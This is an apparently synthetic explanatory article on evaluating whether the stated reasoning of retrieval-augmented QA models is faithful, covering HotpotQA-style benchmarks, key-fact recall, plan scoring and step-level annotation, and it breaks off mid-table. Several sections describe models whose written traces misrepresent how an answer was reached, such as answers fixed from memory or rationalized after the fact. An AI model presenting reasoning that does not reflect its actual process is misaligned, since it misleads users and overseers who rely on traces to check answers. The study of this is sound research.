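# Faithfulness of stated reasoning in retrieval-augmented question answering

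## Retrieval, stated reasoning and the meanings of faithfulness

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a search system selects passages and a language model receives them along with the question it has to answer. The passages may come from Wikipedia, a hospital's guidelines or a firm's own files, and they supply facts that the model never learned in training or learned badly. Developers often have the model write out its reasoning before the answer or alongside it. This written reasoning is a *trace*, and a *step* is one statement or inference within it.

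A reasoning trace looks like a record of how the system got from the documents to the answer, and people treat it as one when they check an answer or look for the page that supports it. The record can be wrong in at least three ways. A step may misreport a passage. Every step may match the passages, but the steps together may fail to establish the answer. Or the argument may be sound but have played no part in producing the answer, because the answer was already fixed. Researchers have used "faithfulness" to mean different things, depending on which of these errors they are testing for, so a system can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. The same ambiguity affects *transparency evaluations*, which score the stated reasoning as well as the final answer.

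### From question to answer

Much of the research uses *multi-hop* questions, whose answers require facts from two or more passages. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) defines a hop as a reasoning step that takes its evidence from a new document. In an example from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a reader who wants to know when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born must first learn that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. The paper calls Yorke the "bridge entity" because he connects the two passages.

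The search part of the system, the retriever, ranks the passages in a collection by how closely they resemble the question and passes the top few to the language model. The retriever that Yang and colleagues used compared words and word pairs, gave rare ones more weight, and cut more than five million Wikipedia paragraphs down to ten. The retrieved passages usually include both useful ones and distractors, which resemble the question but don't help answer it. The language model then takes the question and the passages as input and generates a trace and an answer.

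*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) formalizes this last stage. The model receives a question q and documents D = {d₁, …, d_K}, of which only a subset S* supports the answer. It must produce a plan, citations, reasoning and an answer a. The model is trained to give an answer that matches the reference answer a* and, separately, to produce a trace that is consistent with itself and grounded in the evidence, because a correct answer does not guarantee such a trace.

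Three datasets recur in this research, all built from Wikipedia.

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of paragraphs, each meant to require both paragraphs. In its "distractor" setting, the model gets the two right paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors, and in its "full wiki" setting, the system has to find them itself. The baseline's F1 score (explained below) fell from 59.0 in the distractor setting to 34.4 in the full wiki setting. Yang and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the difficulty of retrieving both paragraphs. Supplying a fixed set of passages, as the distractor setting does, separates search failures from reasoning failures.

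Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions, in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They filled templates with statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts in the form subject, property, object. Many questions concern films and the people behind them, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Each question comes with the chain of statements that leads to its answer. For example, the chain for the question of who founded the company that distributed *La La Land* is that Summit Entertainment distributed the film and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment.

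The hardest of the three is MuSiQue. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, chained single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. To answer one of them, a reader must identify the woman who introduced the Louis XVI style at court, then her mother, then the city in which the mother died, and finally the year Napoleon occupied it. (Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa, Vienna, 1805.)

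The usual scores on all three depend only on the answer. *Exact match* gives a point when the model's answer is the same as the reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. If the reference is "Italy" and the model answers "Turin, Italy", exact match is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/3. *Final-answer accuracy* refers to either score.

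### Four traces for one question

An invented example shows what these scores don't measure. A user asks which country the director of *The Salt Road* was born in, and the retriever returns three passages.

- P1: Marta Rinaldi directed *The Salt Road*. Paolo Conti produced it.
- P2: Marta Rinaldi was born in Turin, Italy.
- P3: Paolo Conti was born in Milan, Italy.

Four systems write four traces, and each gives the final answer "Italy".

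- Trace A: Marta Rinaldi directed *The Salt Road* (P1). Rinaldi was born in Turin, Italy (P2). So the director was born in Italy.
- Trace B: Paolo Conti directed *The Salt Road* (P1). Conti was born in Milan, Italy (P3). So the director was born in Italy.
- Trace C: Paolo Conti produced *The Salt Road* (P1). Marta Rinaldi was born in Turin, Italy (P2).
- Trace D: the same words as trace A. But this model had met the film in its training data and had settled on "Italy" from memory before it wrote a word of the reasoning.

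All four get full marks on exact match and F1. Only A is what a user would hope for, because its model did work from P1 to P2 to the answer.

Trace B fails on *context faithfulness*. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls a step context-faithful if every claim in it either has direct support in the passages or follows validly from them. B's first step fails because, according to P1, Conti was the producer. Its last step, "The director was born in Italy", passes because it follows from P1 and P2, even though B reached it through the wrong person. Checking only the conclusion would therefore miss the error.

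Trace C has no false step, but it lacks *sufficiency*: its steps together should establish the final answer with no missing link, and none of them identifies Rinaldi as the film's director. A reader with P1 open will supply this link without noticing, and an automatic checker that takes the lines one at a time may also miss the gap. Trace B is sufficient in this sense, because the answer would follow if Conti had directed the film.

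Trace D has both properties because it uses the same words as A. It lacks *causal faithfulness*, which requires that the trace reflect what produced the answer. Pham and colleagues call this "process faithfulness" and strictly distinguish it from contextual faithfulness, because either can occur without the other. B might well be causally faithful, if the model really did mistake Conti for the director and reason from that mistake.

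| Trace | Answer correct | Context faithfulness | Sufficiency | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes, if its premises were true | the words do not settle it |
| C | yes | yes | no | the words do not settle it |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no |

The entries for A and D in the last column come from how the two cases were described. A reader couldn't determine them from the traces, which are identical. To address this, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too.

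### Plausible is something else again

All four traces read well, and B reads as well as A to anyone who does not check P1. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) centred their case for a stricter vocabulary on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which is the causal sense above. They warned against confusing the two and gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

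Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people should not rate faithfulness, because they cannot see it. Anyone who already understood the model's process would need no explanation of it, so a human rating can only measure plausibility. They also argued that better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with how the model decided.

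The rule applies only to causal faithfulness. Context faithfulness and sufficiency are relations between texts, so a careful person who has the passages can judge both. Those human judgments are useless for measuring causal faithfulness, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any explanation is completely faithful. An explanation approximates a process and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation and the process differ. They called for grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging explanations simply faithful or unfaithful. Six years later, there is still no settled way to measure it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task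 and the model.

### What the common tools measure

*Ragas* (2023), which introduced a widely used software package of the same name for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems, uses "faithfulness" in yet another sense. It defines an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved context. According to the package's documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the software splits the response into separate claims, checks each against the retrieved passages, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. If the passage gives Einstein's birth as 14 March 1879 in Germany and the response gives 20 March 1879 in Germany, the passage supports one of the two claims, the birthplace, and the score is 0.5.

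This is context faithfulness applied to the response, which is usually the answer without the trace. If the package is given the sentence "The director of *The Salt Road* was born in Italy", the correct score is 1.0, whichever of the four systems wrote it. If all of trace B were submitted as the response, the score should be 2/3, because the context supports two of its three claims. Traces C and D would still score 1.0.

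Other tools follow the same usage. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* offers "groundedness" as a synonym and points out that an unsupported answer may happen to be correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, notes that an answer can also be faithful to a passage that is wrong. The score is useful for catching invented claims. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula under explainability and transparency, which is more questionable because a high score does not show how the system reached its answer.

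Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers use one of two kinds of model. An *entailment model* takes two texts and predicts whether one implies the other. For P1 and the claim "Conti directed *The Salt Road*", the correct output is no. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, a small free classifier that Ragas can use, does a similar job. Neither P1 nor P2 alone implies that the director was born in Italy, so a checker given one passage at a time will reject that claim, even though it follows from the two combined.

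An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to grade another model's output. It can process all the passages, the trace and a list of error types at once, and it can explain its verdict. However, *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such judges tend to favour the first response in a comparison (by 5 to 15 percentage points in earlier work), longer responses, and output from their own model family. When Yadav and colleagues used a judge to classify errors in multi-hop traces, its labels matched those of human annotators in 50 to 75% of cases, depending on the dataset. A step-level score from such a judge is therefore an estimate with a sizeable error.

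### How a right answer comes without right steps

Trace D stands for memory. Language models train on Wikipedia, so a model may be able to answer a Wikipedia question without a passage. *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026) bases its method on this. A small model first answers without reasoning or retrieval, because its guess is often correct or nearly so, and then searches for passages to test the guess.

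In real systems, memory and reading are harder to separate than in the invented case. *MemoReason* (2026) compared questions about real facts with versions that used fictitious facts instead. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, but their wrong answers rarely repeated the real-world fact, so memory affected the reasoning without simply overriding the text. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing out related facts makes a model more likely to recall the right one, so even an answer from memory may depend on the steps before it. Trace D is the extreme case, in which the steps have no effect on the answer.

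Shortcuts are the second route. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) describes systems that answer a question beginning with "Who" by picking out a person from the text. The same shortcut could work on the *Salt Road* question, because Italy is the only country in the three passages. Trivedi and colleagues found a real example in HotpotQA. The question seems to require working out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* and then finding the satirical novel for which he is best known. But a system can skip the first step, because the passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

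Their analysis shows why a model might take such a shortcut. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and can answer the last hop without the earlier results with probability r. Working through all k hops succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while skipping to the last hop can succeed with probability r however long the chain is. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.6, working through every hop is slightly better over two hops, at 0.64, but worse over three, at 0.51, and over four, at 0.41. An earlier study by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), estimated how much of a model's score came from combining facts. For XLNet, a large model of the time, it was 18 of the 72 F1 points on HotpotQA.

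In response, MuSiQue tested every link in a chain by hiding the previous answer from a trained model, and discarded the pair if the model could still answer the next question. It also filtered out questions that a model could answer without any passage. The *Salt Road* question would be discarded, because "in which country was [blank] born?" has only one possible answer in the three passages. Changing Conti's birthplace to Munich would fix the question. Trace B would then end in "Germany" and lose its point, but C and D would still score full marks. Better questions remove some shortcuts, but they cannot make a model write down every link or use what it has written.

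A system can also answer correctly by luck. Yes/no questions make up 31.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA, and Ho and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, or roughly 15% of the dataset.

In HotpotQA, systems must mark the "supporting facts", the sentences that support the answer. Inoue and colleagues objected that one sentence can hold several facts of which only one matters, and they called for "the right answer for the right reason". For 4,588 HotpotQA questions they collected *derivations*, short chains of facts that justify the answer, with three independent versions for each question. They tested these reference chains much as one would test a reasoning trace today. Experts judged 48 of 50 sampled steps derivable from their source sentences, and crowd workers judged 95.2% of the chains enough to answer the question without the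 passages. The first test checks context faithfulness and the second checks sufficiency, though Inoue and colleagues used neither term.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a baseline system reached an F1 of 65 at picking out supporting sentences and 44 at answering, but only 15 at producing the chain of facts. Ho and colleagues suspected that alternative names for the same person lowered the last score, which would account for some of the gap. Inoue and colleagues overreached when they presented their benchmark as a test of "internal reasoning". Comparing a system's chain with a human one shows only whether the system can produce a good justification, so traces A and D would get the same mark.

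Accuracy gives some indication of how sound a system's reasoning steps are on average, but little indication of whether the trace a particular user sees is sound. In arithmetic, faulty steps mostly lead to wrong answers. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) reports that, on 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the model wrote faulty reasoning 118 times and still got the right answer in only 8 of those cases. *Thinking to Recall* likewise found that false facts in a trace lower the chance of a correct answer. But a wrong sum rarely gives the right number by accident, whereas a question about a person's country is easier to get right by accident, because there are few countries and two people on one film crew often come from the same one. Using passages and exam-style texts, Pham and colleagues found that about half of the faulty traces in a deliberately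 difficult test set still ended in the right answer.

That user may have nothing else to rely on. People ask such systems questions because they do not know the answer, so they have to check it by following the steps back to the passages. With trace B, a user who opens P1 finds that Conti was the producer and may reject a correct answer. A user who does not open it comes away believing that Conti directed the film. If the next question is about the director's other films, the system or the user will look up Conti's and get a wrong answer. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point about debugging, teaching and tool-using agents, where one bad intermediate step can spoil later work even though the answer it came with was right.

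This user would have no problem with trace D, because they can check it against P1 and P2 and find no errors. It is a problem for an operator who needs the system's answers to depend on the documents. If an archivist corrects P2 to say that Rinaldi was born in Lugano, Switzerland, the system behind trace A should change its answer to match, but the system behind trace D may still answer "Italy".

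## Counting key facts: the Trust-RAG Compass transparency test

One way to score a trace separately from its answer is to list in advance the intermediate facts the question requires and count how many the model writes down. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this count to measure transparency in their survey, *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. A later revision reports results for nineteen models, the newest from early 2026. Their Trust-RAG Compass Benchmark, or TRC Bench, scores each model on factuality, robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

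The survey sets a broad goal for transparency, which is that people should be able to understand how the retriever chose its passages, how the model combined them with the question, and which passage each part of the output came from. The transparency test covers only a small part of this goal by checking whether the necessary intermediate steps appear in what the model writes.

### Three ratios

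Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 questions from HotpotQA. They gave the model each question with a set of reference passages and prompted it to think about what knowledge the question requires, reason step by step from the references, and output both its reasoning and its answer. They used GPT-4 to help draft a list of *key facts* for each question, which are the intermediate facts they consider essential to answering it. They then used an entailment model called TRUE to compare the list with the output.

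Let the key facts be f₁, …, fₙ and let y be the model's whole output. The evaluators also split y into m atomic statements s₁, …, sₘ, each making a single claim. The three scores are:

- *Recall* = (number of key facts that y entails) / n
- *Precision* = (number of statements that at least one key fact entails) / m
- *Fact density* = (number of key facts that y entails) / m

Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the trace covers. Precision is the share of the trace's statements that match one of those facts. Fact density is meant to show how economically the trace conveys the necessary facts. It has the same numerator as recall but divides by the trace's length, m, instead of the number of necessary facts, n. It therefore equals recall × n/m and adds only the trace's length relative to the number of necessary facts.

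The passages go into the prompt but do not appear in any of these formulas. TRUE compares the output only with the list of key facts, so the test measures context faithfulness indirectly at best, and only if those facts agree with the passages.

### Scoring the *Salt Road* traces

The question about the director of *The Salt Road* needs two key facts: Marta Rinaldi directed the film, and Marta Rinaldi was born in Turin, Italy. Trace A contains both, so its recall is 1. The first two of its three statements each match a key fact. The third, "the director was born in Italy", needs both key facts, but the precision formula counts a statement only if a single key fact entails it. Precision is therefore 2/3, and so is fact density.

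The table gives the scores for the four traces and for three variations on them. It assumes that TRUE makes no mistakes, and it does not count the bare final answer "Italy" as a statement.

| Trace | Recall | Precision | Fact density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A plus "Rinaldi also produced the film" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A with its conclusion changed to "born in Spain" | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
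| A copy of all three passages | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B (names the wrong director) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (leaves out who directed the film) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D (same words as A, answer from memory) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The scores for B and C show why the test is useful. Both traces reach the right answer, but B covers neither key fact and C covers only one.

The variations on A show some of the test's weaknesses. Adding the false statement that Rinaldi produced the film leaves recall at 1, because the two key facts are still there. Precision and density fall to 1/2, but they fall just as far for a trace that copies out the passages and contains neither false statements nor reasoning. Replacing the valid conclusion with an absurd one, Spain, changes no score, because the precision formula already counted the valid conclusion as unsupported.

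Zhou and colleagues intend precision to penalize "unsupported or hallucinated statements". As defined, it also penalizes any inference that combines two facts, which multi-hop questions are designed to elicit. This looks easy to fix by having TRUE compare each statement with the whole list at once. Trace A would then have a precision of 1, and the version that ends in Spain would stay at 2/3.

Small choices in drafting the list of key facts also affect the scores. Suppose GPT-4 had written the second key fact as "Marta Rinaldi was born in Italy". Trace A's statement that she was born in Turin, Italy entails this, so recall stays at 1. But the key fact does not entail trace A's more specific statement, so precision drops to 1/3. If GPT-4 had instead added the conclusion as a third key fact, trace A would score 1 on every metric.

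D has the same scores as A, and no improvement to formulas that take only words as input could change that.

### What nineteen models scored

The main results of TRC Bench use recall alone as the transparency score. The accountability score comes from a separate task, also on 50 HotpotQA questions, in which the model gets ten documents and must cite the ones that support its answer. This score is the citations' F1, so a model loses points for citing irrelevant documents and for leaving out relevant ones. The table shows both scores, out of 100, for eight of the models.

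| Model | Key-fact recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 89.6 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 89.6 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 86.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 81.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 81.6 | 66.8 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct (Mistral) | 80.6 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 70.2 | 96.4 |
| Ministral 8B base (Mistral) | 29.3 | 11.4 |

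GPT-5.4 has the best citation score of all nineteen models, but its recall is more than eleven points below that of Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model that cites much less accurately. The two tasks use different prompts, so the comparison is loose. Still, since GPT-5.4 can cite the right documents 96% of the time, it probably noticed the facts in them but wrote fewer of them down. For a user who wants to check an answer, an accurate citation may be more useful than a restated fact, provided that the model used the source it cites. Checking whether it did requires a different kind of test.

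The six instruction-tuned open models average 82.2 on recall, against 79.6 for the eight commercial models. This comparison doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models are generally ahead of open ones, including on transparency. It excludes the study's five base models, which are all open and have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions.

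Ministral 8B's base and Instruct versions differ by 51 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that base models may have the necessary reasoning ability but fail to ground their answers in the evidence without further training. The base model may also not have followed the prompt. A model that writes one word instead of the requested step-by-step reasoning will score 0, whatever it understood.

The paper also takes the high Claude scores as a sign of "more interpretable and well-structured responses". Recall cannot show this, because it ignores order. Shuffling the sentences of trace A would make it harder to follow without changing its score. Elsewhere the paper is more careful, and warns that "high recall does not necessarily imply high-quality reasoning", since some models produce long traces with low precision or fact density. This is a reason not to use recall alone as the headline figure.

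### From a recall score to a claim about transparency

With only 50 questions, the test is better at separating poor models from good ones than at ranking the good ones. The estimates here assume that the questions are a random sample of HotpotQA, that the reported figure is the average of 50 separate recall scores, and that each model answered each question once. A score between 0 and 1 with mean r has a variance of at most r(1 − r), so the standard error of the average is at most √(r(1 − r)/50), which is 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. If the two errors are independent, the difference between these models has a standard error of up to 7.0 points, so the observed difference of 8.0 could easily be chance. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is 19.4 points, about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference between the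 two Ministral versions is about six times its standard error. All these standard errors are upper bounds, and they would probably be smaller in a question-by-question comparison, because all the models answered the same questions.

Even a real difference in recall may reflect a difference in style. The trace "The film's director comes from Turin, so the answer is Italy" is correct, and a reader can confirm it in seconds from P1 and P2. But its recall is 0, because it never names Rinaldi and so entails neither key fact. The trace does leave out some of the reasoning the prompt asked for, but penalizing that means the score partly measures how fully a model spells things out. GPT-5.4 has low recall but excellent citations, which fits this explanation. Rerunning the test with an instruction to name every person and fact would test it.

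A key-fact list also assumes one route to the answer. Suppose a fourth passage described *The Salt Road* as the first film by an Italian-born director to win a certain prize. A model could answer from that sentence alone, and its trace would have a recall of 0 even though the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond the Answer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how often routes differ by comparing a model's plans for answering questions with reference plans. On HotpotQA, 84.4% of the plans matched fully, 9.2% matched in part and 6.4% could not be matched. They suggest that the unmatched plans may reflect both the model's freedom to split up a question in its own way and the limits of their matching algorithm. Some of the plans were presumably bad. Alternative routes therefore probably affect a minority of HotpotQA questions, but enough to matter when models differ by only a few points.

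Errors in the instruments also affect the scores. If TRUE recognizes a stated key fact 95% of the time and wrongly credits a missing one 5% of the time (invented figures), a model with perfect recall will score 95 and a model with a true recall of 80 will score 77. Such random errors pull scores towards the middle and shrink the differences between models. Errors that depend on style would be worse because they could change the ranking, for instance if TRUE were less accurate on long outputs.

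The key facts can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues used language models to produce reference steps for HotpotQA and had people check them, who accepted 92.5% of the plans and 89.8% of the answers to individual steps. If GPT-4's key facts are about as reliable, a flawless trace would score only around 90. The two top models both scored 89.6, which may reflect errors in the key facts more than the models' own performance.

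Memory also complicates the test, because a model that remembers the relevant Wikipedia articles can state the key facts without reading the passages. An evaluator could remove the passages and measure recall of the key facts on the same 50 questions, which would give a rough estimate of how much of the score a model can get without them.

The test is still useful. It needs no human labels for individual steps, and once the key facts exist, running it on a new model takes only 50 responses and some calls to an entailment model. Zhou and colleagues have published the data and code, so others can repeat it. It works on free text, so developers don't have to redesign a system to use it. It is well suited to comparing successive versions of one system with the same prompt, because style and the choice of questions stay roughly constant. In that setting, a sharp fall in recall is a good reason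 to read the traces. Developers making this comparison should look at all three scores and check whether the final answer was right, since the conclusion can change to Spain without affecting any of the scores.

In their discussion of open challenges, Zhou and colleagues write that current explanation techniques do not adequately show how a system formed its intermediate steps and selected its evidence. They want future benchmarks to test whether each step is correct and faithful.

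### Explanations written with the answer in hand

TRC Bench scores only the visible response, but several of the commercial models in the table can reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing it. The reasoning in the response may then explain an answer that the model has already reached. It could summarize the hidden reasoning accurately, tidy it up, or replace it with a neater account.

Whether this matters for the scores depends on how well a model can explain an answer after the fact. If models were bad at it, a high recall would be some evidence that the model had worked through the steps. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) tested this ability by giving models a question with its correct answer and asking them to explain why the answer was correct. The models also received the supporting evidence in one condition but not in the other. The questions came from MuSiQue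 and from the part of HotpotQA for which Inoue and colleagues had collected derivations, so the explanations could be compared with reference reasoning. The study also asked each model the same questions without the answer, to separate the ones it could already answer from the ones it could not.

The model's explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions it could answer without help. Faulty explanations commonly left out key facts, relied on flawed reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving the model the supporting evidence made its explanations substantially more correct on HotpotQA, but the improvement on MuSiQue was smaller and less consistent.

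The transparency test uses HotpotQA questions and supplies passages, so it resembles the condition in which after-the-fact explanations improved most. A model that chose its answer first could plausibly find the two relevant facts afterwards, write them down and score well. The test would penalize some poor explanations, since omitting key facts lowers recall and padding lowers precision and density. Faulty reasoning is harder to detect this way, because a trace can mention every key fact and still connect them badly.

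A control experiment could show how serious the problem is. The evaluator would give each model the same 50 questions and passages along with the correct answer, ask for an explanation, and compute recall as before. If these explanations scored as well as the ordinary traces, high recall would not be evidence that the reasoning came before the answer. A harder dataset such as MuSiQue might better separate the explanations from the ordinary traces, since supplying the evidence helped less on that dataset.

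This matters to developers because they often produce training data by giving a model questions with their answers and having it write the reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, point out that the model may justify the given answer instead of deriving it. A second model trained on these traces would then learn from reasoning written to justify a known answer, though it will have to find answers itself.

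Peng and colleagues measure the influence of the visible answer at three levels: the wording of the trace, the way the model's uncertainty changes as it writes, and how much the probabilities behind the text depend on the answer. In the ICML version, they also test telling the model to ignore the answer. This instruction reduced the overlap in wording but was counterproductive overall. An explanation can therefore look less like a rationalization even though it is no less of one. Key-fact recall measures only wording, so it is unlikely to detect this.

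### Scoring the plan and the answer to each step

*Beyond the Answer*, the source of the figures on diverging plans, scores intermediate steps differently. Liu and colleagues built a system that makes its steps explicit, in which one component splits the question into sub-questions, a second answers them in order, and a third combines the results into a final answer. They then prepared reference sub-questions and answers for 8,394 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

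The evaluation pairs each predicted sub-question with a reference one. The plan score is the sum of the semantic similarities between paired sub-questions, divided by the number of reference sub-questions. The step-answer score uses the same formula but replaces similarity with the F1 between the paired answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two.

One example asks how many campuses are in the institution that the Desert Studies Center belongs to. The system correctly identifies California State University but then gives 23 campuses, while the reference has 12. Its two sub-questions have similarities of 0.94 and 0.82 to the reference sub-questions, which average to a plan score of 0.88. One of the two step answers is right, for a score of 0.5. The harmonic mean of the two scores is about 0.64, whereas scoring only the final answer would give 0.

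Trace B scores 0.67 overall here, compared with a key-fact recall of 0. Written as sub-questions, its plan is to find out who directed *The Salt Road* and then in which country that person was born. The plan is perfect and scores 1. The step answers score 0.5 because Paolo Conti is wrong but Italy agrees with the reference. The overall score includes credit for knowing how to approach the question, but key-fact recall is closer to what a user needs to know, because both facts that B relies on concern the wrong person.

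Liu and colleagues used this evaluation to count how often a right answer came with a wrong step. They tested a system built mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with GPT-4o making the plans. On *comparison* questions, such as which of two people was born first, the final answer was right but at least one step was wrong in 26.4% of the HotpotQA test questions and 29.8% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA. These cases made up 41% and 49% of the correctly answered questions in this analysis. On two-hop *bridge* questions, where the answer to one step becomes the subject of the next, this happened in only about 2% of the test questions in all three datasets. This is because a system can get both birth dates wrong and still put two people in the right order, but it will rarely find the right birthplace after picking the wrong person. Trace B is one of the rare cases where a bridge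 question was answered correctly despite a wrong step. A transparency score therefore adds the most information beyond final-answer accuracy on comparison questions, and an average over a mixed sample of HotpotQA questions can hide this.

The percentages for comparison questions may be somewhat too high, because the automatic scoring is stricter than human judgement. On HotpotQA, human judges gave the step answers an average of 68.8, while the automatic method gave them 55.8. This is partly because F1 lowers the score for a shorter answer that a person would accept, such as "McComb" for "McComb, Mississippi". F1 can also be too high. If the reference is "Berthold, Margrave of Baden" and the system answers "William, Margrave of Baden", the answer scores 3/4 despite naming the wrong man. A working entailment model would not credit William, which is a point in favour of the key-fact method.

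The key-fact method also applies to more systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their plan-based evaluation may not suit systems that do not lay out their steps as a graph of sub-questions, and most systems write ordinary prose. RAGBench, a collection of 100,000 examples reviewed in Zhou and colleagues' survey, uses no reference steps. Its measures include how relevant the passages are, how much of them the response uses and whether the response is faithful to them. Unlike key-fact recall and the plan-based score, these measures compare the response with the passages.

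## Checking each step against the passages: the GRACE benchmark

Key-fact recall is computed without the passages, so a trace can score well on it while misreporting a document. For the GRACE benchmark, which Pham and colleagues released in 2026, human annotators checked every step of 437 traces against the passages, marked it as faithful or unfaithful, and recorded the type of any error. The labels show how traces go wrong and provide reference answers for testing automatic judges.

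Earlier researchers had also scored traces step by step, but the models they studied answered from memory. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 answers with human labels on 3,360 steps. They retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs after the models had answered, and 77% of the answers had at least one step that these paragraphs did not fully support. Of 40 unsupported steps that they examined closely, 21 were still factually correct. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, matched each step to an entry in Freebase, a public database of facts, and accepted a trace only if the entries formed a path from the question to the right answer. On both of their datasets, the models' answer scores averaged about 16 points higher than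 their reasoning scores. Part of that gap may come from valid steps that Freebase lacked or the matching missed.

GRACE gives the model the passages and instructs it to use nothing else when writing the trace. If the passages don't support a step, the model is at fault for writing it, even if a better search would have found the missing fact.

### Building the benchmark

Pham and colleagues collected traces from eight open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from MuSiQue (only those with three or four hops), 2WikiMultihopQA, ReClor and LogiQA. The last two consist of exam questions about a short text, taken from American admission tests for business and law schools (ReClor) and Chinese civil service exams (LogiQA). The models had to reason in numbered steps and cite the passages they used. They produced about 160,000 traces, with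 more than 640,000 steps in total.

To find out what kinds of errors occur, Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B criticize a sample of the steps without giving it a list of error types. It found fault with more than 30,000 of them. Software grouped criticisms with similar meanings into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight categories. Four of these are errors in handling evidence and account for at least 97% of the errors on the two Wikipedia datasets. The other four are errors of deduction, such as reversing a condition or turning "almost all" into "every", and account for at least 98% of the errors on the exam questions.

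The categories might reflect how one model describes errors, so Pham and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, and arrived at the same eight. This is reassuring, but people again merged the clusters, and some could have gone into other categories. For example, in the second run they put a cluster named "False Negative Context Claim" under misreadings of an argument, though judging by its name, it would fit just as well under overlooked evidence.

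Three language models then judged all the steps using these categories. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful in 79.2% of cases. Pham and colleagues drew a training set of 6,915 traces mainly from those with high agreement. For the test set, they chose traces on which the judges disagreed, to keep it difficult. One of two pairs of annotators labelled each of these traces, with each annotator working independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The resulting test set contains the 437 traces, with 2,044 steps.

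The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on faithfulness and 0.75 on the type of error. Kappa discounts chance agreement and equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. For example, two people who each call 40% of steps unfaithful would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they actually agreed on about 91%. People can therefore judge context faithfulness fairly consistently, even on traces on which language models disagree.

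### Four errors with evidence

Pham and colleagues illustrate each of the four evidence errors with a step from MuSiQue.

| Error | What is wrong with the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
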